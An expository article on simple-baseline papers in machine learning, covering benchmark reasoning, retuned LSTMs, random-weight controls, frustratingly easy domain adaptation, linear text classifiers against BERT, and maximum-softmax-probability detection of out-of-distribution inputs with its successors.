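# Simple-baseline papers as a corrective in machine learning and AI safety

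## What a simple-baseline paper is and what it can show

A simple-baseline paper is a machine learning paper whose main claim is that a simple method matches or beats more elaborate published ones. The simple method might be a rule that ignores its input, a decades-old technique set up more carefully than before, or a copy of the elaborate method with its central part replaced by random numbers. Most machine learning papers propose something new and report that it scores higher than earlier work. Simple-baseline papers give readers a reason to doubt some of those reports. Researchers have written them about language processing, image recognition and methods meant to make AI systems safer.

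### How a machine learning paper supports a claim

A method is a procedure for turning data into a model, the fitted program that makes predictions. To show that a new method is good, researchers run it on a benchmark. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes four components of a benchmark: a learning problem that fixes what the model must predict, a standard dataset split into training and evaluation sets, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Its example is MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model has to name the digit, and the metric is accuracy, the percentage of images it gets right. Current methods reach about 99.87%, so researchers regard MNIST as essentially solved.

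The score is an average. Take a model $f$, an evaluation set $D_e$ of inputs $x_i$ with correct answers $y_i$, and a function $\ell$ that assigns a penalty to each prediction. The empirical error is

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

A model's expected error is its average penalty on fresh data from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the error measured on the evaluation data is a fair estimate of the expected error. The evaluation data must be independent of the models, so nobody may train on it. The examples must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. If these conditions hold, a reader may conclude that one model does better than another on this problem. The comparison doesn't show why it does better, and most problems arise when people try to explain that.

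A score also means little unless we know what a trivial method would score. *Simple Control Baselines for Evaluating Transfer Learning* (Atanov, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier with 0.9 accuracy. If the dataset has 1,000 equally common classes, that is impressive, since a guess would be right one time in a thousand. If 90% of the images belong to one class, a program that always names that class does just as well. Such a program is a trivial predictor, meaning one that returns a constant, or applies a fixed rule with nothing fitted to the data.

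Nearly every method has settings that training does not learn, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each correction moves the model. Tuning means choosing these settings using held-out data that is separate from the evaluation set. It can take a lot of compute, and it can affect results as much as the method does.

A baseline is a method that authors compare their new method against. Authors choose their own baselines and usually run them too, and they have an incentive to spend their tuning effort on the new method. In *Use Proper Baselines!*, Reiter describes a new PhD student whose algorithm beat a published result slightly but beat the baselines he had implemented himself by a wide margin. He had tuned his algorithm carefully but hadn't tuned those baselines at all. Reiter suspects that established researchers do similar things and often get away with it, because it is hard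 for reviewers to judge how well somebody tuned a baseline.

*Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines* (Ellington, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of baseline comparison. An ablation removes a component of the proposed method, such as one term of the training objective, to check whether the score drops. A simple-baseline comparison checks whether a simpler class of model reaches the same score. A state-of-the-art comparison tests the method against the best existing models of similar complexity.

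A method can beat the state of the art even if its novel part contributed nothing. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, complain that authors too often propose many changes without a proper ablation, when only one of them produced the improvement or the gain came from tuning. They suspect that peer review encourages this by rewarding technical novelty. An ablation would catch some of these cases, but it removes parts of the elaborate method one at a time. A simple baseline starts from almost nothing, so it can show that the whole elaborate method was unnecessary.

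### Four kinds of simple-baseline paper

Some simple-baseline papers show that a trivial method is competitive with an elaborate one. Others show that an old method catches up once someone tunes it, that a random control scores as well as the full method, or that the reported gain disappears under a stricter test.

Failing to beat a trivial baseline can be embarrassing, since the failure can be found without new experiments. One large study had reported the errors of several image models on depth estimation, the task of judging how far away each point in a picture is. Atanov and colleagues compared these with the error that a different paper had reported for a "blind guess", the single constant answer with the lowest average error. All the models performed at the level of the blind guess.

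Old methods catch up mostly because their original users had less computing power and fewer tricks. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared the LSTM, a type of network from 1997 that reads text one word at a time, with two newer designs: the Recurrent Highway Network and NAS, an architecture found by automated search. They tuned all three with the same automatic tuner. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, the best published figures were 65.4 for the highway network and 62.4 for NAS, while a large LSTM from 2014 had scored 78.4. After tuning, with 24 million parameters each, the LSTM reached 58.3, NAS 59.7 and the highway network 62.2.

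Melis and colleagues also found that retraining the same model with the same settings changed its perplexity by about 0.4, and they judged a gap of 1.0 to be a robust difference. The LSTM's lead over NAS is only slightly larger than that, and on a third dataset the differences between the LSTM and the highway network nearly disappeared. Melis and colleagues thought the highway network had gained less from their tuner because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly in the original paper, and they call this nearly unavoidable when people develop a model.

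The winning LSTM was not entirely old, however. It used two techniques that the 2014 version lacked, one for sharing parameters between input and output and one for preventing overfitting. Without the first, its perplexity rose from 58.3 to 63.2, and without the second, to 64.5. Either score would have put it behind the published NAS result. Melis and colleagues showed that the LSTM's core is as good as its rivals' when everything around it is equally modern.

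A random control is a copy of a method with one component fixed at random values, used to test whether what that component learns matters. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) applied this control to sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a language model's internal activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. People use them to look for human-readable concepts inside a model. Versions with part of the network frozen at random values scored 0.87 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

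Random controls are worth running because they do not always come out this way. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) reports the same check on models pretrained on brain-wave recordings. It measures performance by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On one task, the model BIOT scored 0.836 with its pretrained weights and 0.835 with random weights. On another, the model REVE scored 0.767 with its pretrained weights and 0.574 with random ones. Pretraining added almost nothing to BIOT's score but accounted for about 72% of REVE's margin over guessing.

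A third result from the same work lies in between and is probably the most typical. On the CHB-MIT dataset, pretrained REVE reached 0.793, REVE with random weights 0.691, and a random projection of the raw signal 0.505. The untrained architecture accounts for about two thirds of the pretrained model's improvement over guessing. If a paper reported only the 0.793, readers might credit the whole improvement to pretraining.

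An elaborate method often loses its advantage over a simple baseline when the test changes. Atanov and colleagues cite an example from robot navigation, in which Sax and colleagues compared policies that used a camera with a "blind" policy that had no visual input. In environments they had not been trained in, the camera policies performed about as well as the blind one, whether they were trained from scratch or built on state-of-the-art visual representations.

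### What follows from a matched score

Suppose researchers cite an elaborate method's high score as evidence that its component X works, and someone then reaches the same score without X. An observation supports a hypothesis only to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Because the score can be reached whether or not X works, it is not evidence for X.

Freiesleben and Zezulka give this the general form $M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$, meaning that measurements $M$ of a set of models $F$ support an inference $I$ only together with some assumptions $A$. In the usual paper, the unstated assumption is that only X could have produced the difference. A simple baseline that scores the same shows that this assumption is false, without changing the measurement.

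This does not show that X is useless. X may help on harder data or with less training data. It may also have the same effect as another ingredient, so that removing only one of them changes nothing. Lipton and Steinhardt warn that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method. An elaborate method can also have benefits that the metric does not measure. Ellington and colleagues, who are enthusiastic about simple baselines, grant that a matched score does not assess contributions such as interpretability or scientific insight.

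Matching or beating a more complex method also doesn't show that the baseline is good. Both methods may be bad, as with the depth estimates, or the benchmark may be too easy to separate them. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a study of a reading-comprehension dataset built from news articles, on which simpler networks and linear classifiers had outperformed complicated architectures. The study found that 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. The other 25% were ambiguous or contained errors. The dataset therefore had very few questions that could show whether a model was able to combine information across a passage.

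Sometimes a simple baseline scores well because the metric is inadequate. Korznikov and colleagues conclude from their random controls that the standard scores are not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has learned meaningful features. A particular autoencoder may still have learned some. The comparison also has to be fair to both methods, since an author who wants the simple method to win can neglect to tune the elaborate one.

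### A worked example

In an invented example, a trivial predictor scores 50 points on a benchmark. A paper reports 70 for an existing baseline and 80 for its new method. Another group then tunes the baseline properly and gets 79. Rerunning any trained method with a different random seed typically shifts its score by 1 point.

| System | Score | Points above trivial | Share of the new method's gain |
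|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial predictor | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| Baseline as published | 70 | 20 | 67% |
| Baseline after tuning | 79 | 29 | 97% |
| New method | 80 | 30 | 100% |

The paper claimed a gain of 10 points, but properly tuning the baseline reduces that gain to one point. The last column gives the ratio that Ellington and colleagues call simple baseline strength. By that measure, the tuned baseline performs nearly as well as the new method.

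The remaining 1-point gap might be noise. If the standard deviation of a single run is 1 point, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2}$, or about 1.4 points. If two equally good methods were each run once, the new one would lead by a point or more about a quarter of the time. The original 10-point gap was about seven standard deviations wide, so noise could not plausibly explain it. It came from comparing a tuned method with an untuned one. To test whether the remaining gap is real, somebody could run each method eight times and compare the averages, which would reduce the standard deviation of the difference to half a point.

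Even then, we wouldn't know how well the new method had been tuned. If it was tuned hard, 80 may be its best score. If it was barely tuned, as much tuning as the baseline received might raise it to 85, and the simple-baseline paper would have repeated the original mistake, this time by under-tuning the new method. The example also lacks a ceiling, which Atanov and colleagues recommend estimating by training a model from scratch on as much data as possible. If the ceiling is 81, a true gain of one point closes half of the remaining distance and might be very valuable. If it is 99, one point closes a twentieth of the distance, and both methods are far from solving the problem. The example also doesn't show how the methods would compare on a second dataset.

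### A precursor from 1993

Holte (1993), *Very Simple Classification Rules Perform Well on Most Commonly Used Datasets*, made this kind of comparison long before the current style of paper existed. Its simple method is a program called 1R, which classifies every example by a single attribute. For a medical dataset, 1R might pick one test result, divide its range into intervals and assign the most common diagnosis to each. Holte compared 1R with C4, a leading program of the time, on 16 commonly used datasets. C4 builds decision trees that can check several attributes in turn. For each dataset, he trained on a random two thirds of the examples, tested on the rest, and averaged the results over 25 such splits. 1R was 5.7 percentage points less accurate on average. Two datasets caused much of that gap, and on the other 14 it trailed by 3.1 points.

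One attribute was not always enough. On a chess-endgame dataset 1R scored 67.6% and C4 99.2%. On a breast-cancer dataset 1R's 68.7% was close to C4's 72.0%, but only because neither had learned much, since always naming the more common class scores 70.3%. Holte conceded that his datasets left out "hard" problems such as predicting protein structure, but he argued that most of the datasets were typical of a class of real problems that often arises in practice. For that class, he argued, a program that produces a more complex rule must justify it with correspondingly higher accuracy.

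## "Frustratingly easy" methods in language processing

Simple-baseline papers took their familiar form in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. In the 2000s, most systems in the field worked in two stages. A program turned a text into features, which are numbers such as 1 if a certain word is present and 0 if it is absent. A linear classifier then multiplied each feature by a learned weight and added up the results. Researchers could easily test a simple idea by changing the features and leaving everything else alone. Hal Daumé III did this in 2007, and other researchers later borrowed his title.

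### Three copies of every feature

Domain adaptation is the problem of adapting a model trained on one kind of text, the source domain, to another, the target domain. *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (Daumé, 2007) addresses the case where there is a large labelled collection of source text, such as newswire, and a small labelled collection of target text, such as biomedical abstracts. A model trained only on newswire will make mistakes on the abstracts, and there may be too few abstracts to train a good model on them alone.

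Daumé's method changes the data and leaves the learning algorithm as it was. Take an example with feature list $x$. The method creates three blocks, each as long as $x$: a shared block, a source-only block and a target-only block. A source example fills the shared and source-only blocks, and a target example fills the shared and target-only blocks:

$$\Phi^s(x) = \langle x, x, \mathbf{0} \rangle, \qquad \Phi^t(x) = \langle x, \mathbf{0}, x \rangle$$

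Here $\mathbf{0}$ is a block of zeros. An ordinary classifier then trains on all the examples together. Daumé did the conversion with ten lines of Perl.

His example is part-of-speech tagging, with the Wall Street Journal as the source and a set of computer hardware reviews as the target. It uses two features. One is 1 if the word is "the", and the other is 1 if the word is "monitor".

| Word and domain | Shared block | Source-only block | Target-only block |
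|---|---|---|---|
| "the", Journal | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| "the", reviews | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| "monitor", Journal | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| "monitor", reviews | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

"The" is a determiner everywhere, so the classifier can give it a weight of 1 for "determiner" in the shared block. "Monitor" is more often a verb in the Journal and a noun in the reviews, so the classifier can give it a weight of 1 for "verb" in the source-only block and a weight of 1 for "noun" in the target-only block. "Monitor" then scores 1 as a verb and 0 as a noun in the Journal, and the reverse in the reviews. Without the copies, the two uses would have identical features and would have to get the same tag.

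Many classifiers also penalise large weights, usually by the sum of their squares, which encourages sharing. If a feature needs a weight of 1 in both domains, storing it once in the shared block adds 1 to the penalty, while storing it separately in the other two blocks adds 2. *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation* (2016) describes each domain's weights under this method as a common part plus a domain-specific part.

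Daumé tested the method against seven others in 20 settings, on tasks that label every word in a text, such as finding names, parts of speech and phrase boundaries. Most of the other methods were obvious ones, like training on the source alone, on the target alone, or on both pooled. The strongest was a 2004 method that trains first on the source, then on the target with a penalty for moving away from the source weights. The table gives error rates in percent for four of the settings.

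| Target text | Source only | Target only | Pooled | 2004 method | Copied features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical abstracts | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.99 | 3.61 |
| Switchboard conversations | 15.90 | 4.15 | 4.50 | 3.60 | 3.51 |
| Brown corpus, all sections | 6.35 | 5.75 | 4.80 | 4.72 | 4.65 |
| Brown corpus, section "cm" | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.08 | 4.89 |

Daumé marked his method as first in 12 of the 20 settings. It had the lowest error in eight, tied for lowest in two, and trailed by 0.01 or 0.02 points in the other two, which he treated as ties.

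The eight losses were on the eight sections of the Brown corpus. Plain pooling beat the copied features on all eight, and a model trained only on the source beat them on five. The source-only model also beat a model trained only on the target on all eight. Daumé suggests that the domains there are so similar that separating them has little to offer. Users can test for this in advance by training the two single-domain models first, then copying the features only if the target-only model wins. His results include one exception to this rule, a name-finding task on which the source-only model beat the target-only model but the copied features still tied for the best result.

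The most elaborate competing method was a model that Daumé himself had published with Daniel Marcu in 2006, which sorted every example into general and domain-specific kinds. Its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the copied features on most tasks and better on the Brown sections. But it took about ten times as long to train and also needed several rounds of tuning.

### Borrowing the title

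Tommasi and Caputo used the phrase for an image-recognition method in 2013, in *Frustratingly Easy NBNN Domain Adaptation*. Two years later came Sun, Feng and Saenko (2015), in *Return of Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation*, who took up a case that Daumé's method can't handle, in which nobody has labelled any target data. Their method, CORAL, uses covariances, which measure how pairs of features rise and fall together. If $D_S$ holds the source examples, and $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the source and target covariances with a small constant added for stability, CORAL computes

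$$D_S^* = D_S \, C_S^{-1/2} \, C_T^{1/2}.$$

The first multiplication removes the correlations among the source features, and the second adds those of the target features. A classifier then trains on the adjusted source examples. The method takes four lines of MATLAB.

CORAL averaged 78.0% accuracy on Amazon product reviews, where a classifier trained on one product category has to judge whether reviews in another, such as kitchen appliances, are positive. A classifier with no adaptation got 76.7%, and a reweighting method from 2006 got 77.8%, so CORAL's lead on text was small. Worryingly for the literature, three more complicated published methods scored 63.0%, 69.6% and 71.7%, all below the classifier with no adaptation. CORAL helped more on images, where it raised a fine-tuned network's average accuracy on a standard set of office objects from 65.5% to 69.4%.

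The easy methods soon became more complicated. *Deep CORAL* (Sun and Saenko, 2016) turned the alignment step into a term in a neural network's training objective, and *Parameter Augmentation* did something similar with Daumé's shared and separate weights.

Daumé and Sun et al. were offering new methods and advertising how easy they were, more than arguing that earlier papers had drawn the wrong conclusions. That argument is harder to make, because a critic has to show that the simple method performs comparably on the datasets those papers used, and that the comparison is fair. A new method only needs to be useful somewhere, so losing on the Brown corpus does little to weaken Daumé's paper.

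### Word pairs against early neural networks

In *Baselines and Bigrams* (2012), Wang and Manning proposed a small variation on old classifiers and argued that researchers had been choosing their baselines carelessly. They focused on sentiment classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative. The usual baseline was a "bag of words", which records which words appear but not their order. Some researchers thought this could not work on short snippets, because a phrase like "killing cancer" is positive although both its words are negative. Others had therefore built systems with hand-written rules for reversing sentiment, or neural networks that combine words step by step into phrases.

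Wang and Manning's method starts from a number for each word, the log-count ratio:

$$r_j = \log \frac{p_j / \lVert p \rVert_1}{q_j / \lVert q \rVert_1}$$

Here $p_j$ is one plus the number of positive training reviews that contain word $j$, $q_j$ is the same for negative reviews, and $\lVert p \rVert_1$ and $\lVert q \rVert_1$ are the totals over all words. If a word makes up 0.3% of the positive total and 0.1% of the negative total, its log ratio is $\log 3$, or about 1.1. A word with equal shares of both totals has a log ratio of 0.

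Naive Bayes, one of the oldest text classifiers, adds up these ratios for the words in a review. A support vector machine (SVM) learns its weights jointly by looking for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. Wang and Manning combined the two by replacing the 1 that marks a word's presence with that word's ratio and training an SVM on the result. They then pulled the learned weights part of the way towards their average size, which keeps the classifier close to Naive Bayes unless the SVM is very confident. They also added bigrams, or pairs of adjacent words, so that "not good" became its own feature.

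| Method | One-sentence movie reviews | Full-length IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SVM, single words | 76.2% | 86.95% |
| Naive Bayes, single words | 77.9% | 83.55% |
| Naive Bayes, with bigrams | 79.0% | 86.59% |
| Combined method, with bigrams | 79.4% | 91.22% |
| Best neural result they cite | 77.7% | 89.23% |

The neural network in the middle column is a recursive autoencoder pretrained on Wikipedia. It seems to gain 1.5 points over the single-word SVM, but it is 1.7 points behind the combined method. Wang and Manning put the threshold for a significant difference on this dataset at 0.8 points. Even single-word Naive Bayes equals the neural network. Whether the neural model looked like progress depended on which ordinary classifier it was compared with.

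The pattern was weaker elsewhere. On customer reviews, the combined method scored 81.8% and a method that uses sentence structure scored 81.4%, a difference well within the noise. Bigrams helped in every sentiment test, but they made little difference when sorting texts by topic and sometimes hurt. According to a follow-up note on Stanford NLP's *Baselines and Bigrams* page, at least a couple more 2012 conference papers reported results on these datasets that were no better than those of a linear classifier with bigrams.

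### Averaging word vectors

By the middle of the decade, researchers were using word vectors, lists of a few hundred numbers learned from large amounts of text so that words used in similar ways get similar lists. To compare whole sentences, they needed sentence vectors, which many produced with recurrent networks. Wieting and colleagues had found that simpler methods beat these networks, especially on kinds of text absent from training, but their approach needed a large labelled dataset.

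Arora, Liang and Ma (2017), in *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Baseline for Sentence Embeddings*, did without one. For a sentence $s$ they take a weighted average of its word vectors $v_w$:

$$v_s = \frac{1}{|s|} \sum_{w \in s} \frac{a}{a + p(w)} \, v_w$$

Here $|s|$ is the number of words in the sentence, $p(w)$ is how often the word occurs in a large body of text, and $a$ is a small constant. If $a$ is 0.001, a word that makes up 5% of all text gets a weight of about 0.02, and one that occurs once in 100,000 words gets 0.99. Common words like "the" therefore contribute very little to the average.

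The second step finds the first principal component $u$ of the sentence vectors, which is the single direction that accounts for the most variation among them, and removes it from each:

$$v_s \leftarrow v_s - u u^{\top} v_s$$

Arora and colleagues justify the recipe with a model of how people produce text. In this model, most words in a sentence depend on its topic, but some appear out of context, and others, such as "and", are frequent whatever the topic. The weights and the subtraction reduce the influence of words that carry little information about the topic.

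The method beat supervised networks, including LSTMs, on tests of how similar two sentences are in meaning. Some of its advantage over plain averaging comes from the subtraction, since applying the same step to plain averages narrows the gap, but the weighted version still scores higher. Choosing $a$ well also takes some labelled data.

Arora and colleagues recommended their method as the baseline to beat, particularly where labelled data is scarce. In *Baseline Needs More Love*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2018) tested how much neural networks add to the word vectors they are built on by replacing the network with averaging, or with taking the largest value in each position, and comparing the results across 17 datasets. On Yahoo questions sorted by topic, a combination of the two operations reached 73.53% accuracy, against 73.43% for a convolutional network with 29 layers.

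In their most informative experiment, they trained an LSTM on sentences with the words shuffled and tested it on normal ones. On Yahoo topic classification, its accuracy went from 72.78% to 72.89%, so word order had contributed nothing measurable. On classifying Yelp reviews as positive or negative, it fell from 95.11% to 93.49%, which is about what simple pooling scores there. This is better evidence than a matched score alone because it shows what the LSTM was adding and on which task.

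One comparison overstates the simple method's advantage. Shen and colleagues quote a 2015 paper's score of 70.84% for an LSTM on the Yahoo data, but the LSTM they trained themselves for the shuffling test scored 72.78% on the same data. Using their own figure cuts the simple method's lead from 2.7 points to about 0.8.

Pooling also lost to older methods on short sentences. Its best score on the one-sentence movie reviews that Wang and Manning had used was 78.2%, compared with 81.5% for a convolutional network from 2014 and 79.4% for Wang and Manning's use of word pairs six years earlier. *No Training Required*, a later paper on sentence encoders with random weights, still described it as unclear how much trained sentence encoders improve on raw word vectors.

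### Linear classifiers against language models

In 2018 Google released BERT, a neural network pretrained on a large amount of text. Users could fine-tune it, or train it further, on their own task, and this became the normal way to classify text. *Linear Classifier* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) re-examined a published comparison of methods on six collections of legal documents, without proposing a new method. The comparison had included a linear SVM, which had received little attention. The SVM used TF-IDF features, which count a word for more if it is frequent in the document and rare in other documents.

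The table shows micro-F1, a score that balances missed labels against wrong ones across all decisions. The "adjusted" SVM uses cross-validation on the training data to shift the cut-off for each label. The last column gives Lin and colleagues' results from running BERT with a standard software package and a search over its settings.

| Documents | SVM as published | SVM, adjusted | BERT as published | BERT run directly |
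|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights cases (A) | 64.5 | 68.6 | 71.2 | 61.9 |
| Human rights cases (B) | 74.6 | 76.1 | 79.7 | 69.8 |
| US Supreme Court opinions | 78.2 | 78.9 | 68.3 | 67.1 |
| EU laws | 71.3 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 70.8 |
| Contract clauses | 87.2 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 87.0 |
| Terms of service | 95.4 | 95.1 | 95.6 | 95.4 |

BERT clearly beat the linear baseline only on the human rights cases, and only when run as in the original paper. By default, BERT reads just the first 512 tokens (word pieces) of a document. The original paper had split long documents into 64 segments and combined the results, and Lin and colleagues reproduced its scores once they did the same. Without the linear baseline, someone running BERT with its default settings might have accepted its score of 61.9 as reasonable. The baseline also took little compute. On the Supreme Court opinions, the adjusted SVM trained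 in about two minutes on a CPU, while BERT, including the search over its settings, took more than three hours on four GPUs.

The published BERT score of 68.3 already used the segments, so truncation doesn't explain the Supreme Court result. The best of six other pretrained models in that comparison reached 76.6, also below the SVM. Lin and colleagues suggest that word counts provide enough information when documents are long. Their evidence comes from one legal benchmark, and 89% of its terms-of-service texts have no label, which leaves little room for the methods' scores to differ.

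Recent papers regularly compare the same baseline with newer models, with mixed results. *Large Language Models for Detection of Life-Threatening Texts* (2025) reports high scores for TF-IDF on two datasets with balanced classes, but fine-tuned language models scored highest, Llama-2 on one and Mistral on the other. A third language model, Gemma, did worse than BERT.

The clearest recent case of word counts beating a fine-tuned encoder is in *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tests how far a small text encoder called Laya can shrink. On 1,008 items from six tasks, TF-IDF word counts with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, got 89.9% right and the fine-tuned encoder got 84.2%. The gap is well outside the error bars, but *Sirius-Tiamat* warns that the comparison is uneven. Each linear classifier trained on its own task's examples, including 443 for a human resources task, while the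 encoder trained on one general set of 2,818 examples with none from that task.

Researchers also put very different amounts of effort into the baseline. *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference* (2025) leaves logistic regression at its default settings to focus on the effect of the features. *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), which classifies reports of software vulnerabilities, tunes logistic regression on validation data. It also keeps common words such as "not" and "without" because they can change what a report means, though many TF-IDF pipelines remove them. *Bug Severity Classification with Fine-Tuned Open LLMs* (2026) tunes several TF-IDF classifiers by ten-fold cross-validation, which makes them a more demanding test for the language models. Simple methods need checking too, as the dispute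 over a 2023 text classifier built on the gzip compression program showed.

Linear classifiers are now also used to study datasets. *Forgotten Words* (2026), on detecting dementia from speech in Filipino and English, runs TF-IDF with logistic regression to measure how much of the signal lies in word choice alone. The score would show whether surface vocabulary is enough or a model needs context. In practice, the main limitation of a linear classifier is that it needs labelled examples of each task, whereas a large language model can work from a description. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (2026) includes both options in its comparison, with TF-IDF trained on labelled texts and a language model given no examples.

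## Maximum softmax probability for detecting unfamiliar inputs

The earlier baselines were separate models that somebody had to train, but the next one is a number that a classifier already produces. An image classifier always answers with one of the classes it learned in training, so one that learned only dogs, cats and horses will label a truck as one of those animals. The truck is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. A user would want a warning about the truck, and also about a dog that the classifier mistakes for a cat.

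Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed detecting both kinds of examples with one simple score, the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. They worried, for example, that a medical diagnosis model might give confident answers on difficult cases when it should refer them to a person.

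### The score and how to measure it

The last layer of a classifier produces a number for each class, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities that add up to 1. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}, \qquad \text{MSP}(x) = \max_k \, p_k$$

Suppose a photo of a dog gets logits of 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the probability of "dog" is 54.6/58.3, or 0.94. A photo of a truck might get logits of 2, 1 and 1, which give a top probability of 0.58. A user who flags every input with a top probability below 0.7 would accept the dog and flag the truck. This method takes no retraining and no examples of unfamiliar inputs.

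Any threshold is a compromise between missing trucks and raising false alarms about dogs. AUROC avoids choosing a threshold by measuring how well the score ranks familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. Suppose three familiar images score 0.95, 0.90 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.80 and 0.55. Of the six pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the familiar image scores higher in all but one (0.60 and 0.80), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Papers on this topic usually multiply AUROC by 100, as the rest of this section does, so random guessing scores 50.

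AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so a detector can do well even if its softmax probabilities are far too high, as they often are. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average top probability was 91%. Real digits usually scored even higher, so the AUROC was still 90.

AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, and a threshold flags 90% of unfamiliar inputs and 10% of familiar ones, more than 99% of the alarms will be false. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore reported a second measure that takes rarity into account.

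### A floor for later methods

They tested the score on images, text and speech. For detecting a classifier's mistakes, the AUROC was 97 on handwritten digits, 93 on CIFAR-10 (small photos in ten classes), 87 on CIFAR-100 (similar photos in 100 classes) and 82 on film reviews. The table shows some of their results for unfamiliar inputs.

| What the model learned | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
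| CIFAR-10 photos | Photos of scenes | 95 |
| CIFAR-100 photos | Photos of scenes | 91 |
| Handwritten digits | Letters in various typefaces | 85 |
| Film reviews | Product reviews | 95 |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other newsgroup topics | 75 |
| English speech | Chinese speech | 85 |
| Parts of speech in newswire | Tweets | 80 |
| Parts of speech in newswire | Weblogs | 61 |

The weblogs resemble newswire, so the tagger was nearly as confident on them as on its usual text. Its average top probability on the weblogs was 93%.

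Hendrycks and Gimpel also improved on their own baseline. They attached a second network that reconstructs the input, and trained a scorer on the result to separate clean examples from artificially distorted ones. The average AUROC rose from 80 to 97 on speech and from 93 to 100 on digits. In the speech test, background noise barely affected the classifier's error rate, so its probabilities were of little use for detecting the noise. The scorer had an advantage because it had trained on distorted examples, though the speech test used different kinds of noise.

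Hendrycks and Gimpel wrote that they hoped future research would surpass their baseline. Wang and Manning's paper argued that earlier gains came from weak comparisons, but Hendrycks and Gimpel had few competing methods to argue against. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection". Their baseline set a minimum that later methods should beat, and researchers have since argued about how many do.

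### The successors

*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, the first well-known successor. ODIN divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying softmax, and nudges each pixel in the direction that raises the top probability. These two steps widen the gap in top probability between familiar and unfamiliar images. The paper reported that, with a threshold that keeps 95% of familiar images, the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted fell from 34.7% to 4.3%.

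Other methods measure distance. A network's second-to-last layer turns an image into a list of features, $h(x)$. The Mahalanobis method computes the average feature list $\mu_i$ for each class and the covariance $\Sigma$ of the features, and then finds the distance to the nearest class average:

$$\min_i \; (h(x) - \mu_i)^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} (h(x) - \mu_i)$$

A large distance suggests an unfamiliar input. A related method uses the distance to the nearest training examples.

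A third group works with the logits directly. The max-logit score is $\max_k z_k$, and the energy score is, up to its sign, $\log \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Both keep the overall size of the logits, which softmax discards. If every logit for the dog photo rose by 3, from (4, 1, 0) to (7, 4, 3), its MSP would still be 0.94, but its max logit would go from 4 to 7 and its energy score from 4.07 to 7.07. The logarithm of the MSP is the max logit minus this energy score. The overall size of the logits is useful because unfamiliar images tend to produce smaller features than familiar ones.

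### Re-tests on standard datasets

The inventors of several of these methods claimed state-of-the-art results on datasets they chose themselves. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared MSP, ODIN and Mahalanobis on 16 pairs of image datasets, one familiar and one unfamiliar in each pair, using the same network and training schedule throughout. They first tested the methods without any unfamiliar images for tuning.

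ODIN and Mahalanobis each beat MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, but the margins were small. Twelve of ODIN's 14 wins were by less than one point, and it lost by 6.7 points when the familiar images were CIFAR-10 and the unfamiliar ones were celebrity faces. Averaged over all 16 pairs, ODIN gained about 0.1 points and Mahalanobis about 1.5.

ODIN can score below MSP if the size of its nudge is poorly chosen, so Tajwar and colleagues set the nudge to zero in this first test. When they instead picked the best settings for each pair of familiar and unfamiliar datasets, ODIN sometimes improved greatly. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and photos of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, its score rose from 81.2 to 96.2, compared with 80.7 for MSP. Much of ODIN's advantage therefore depended on knowing in advance what the unfamiliar inputs would look like, which a user often can't know.

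The ranking also changed with the amount of training data. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on a tenth of each dataset, MSP beat Mahalanobis on nine of the 16 pairs. They attribute this to the covariance matrix that Mahalanobis uses, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

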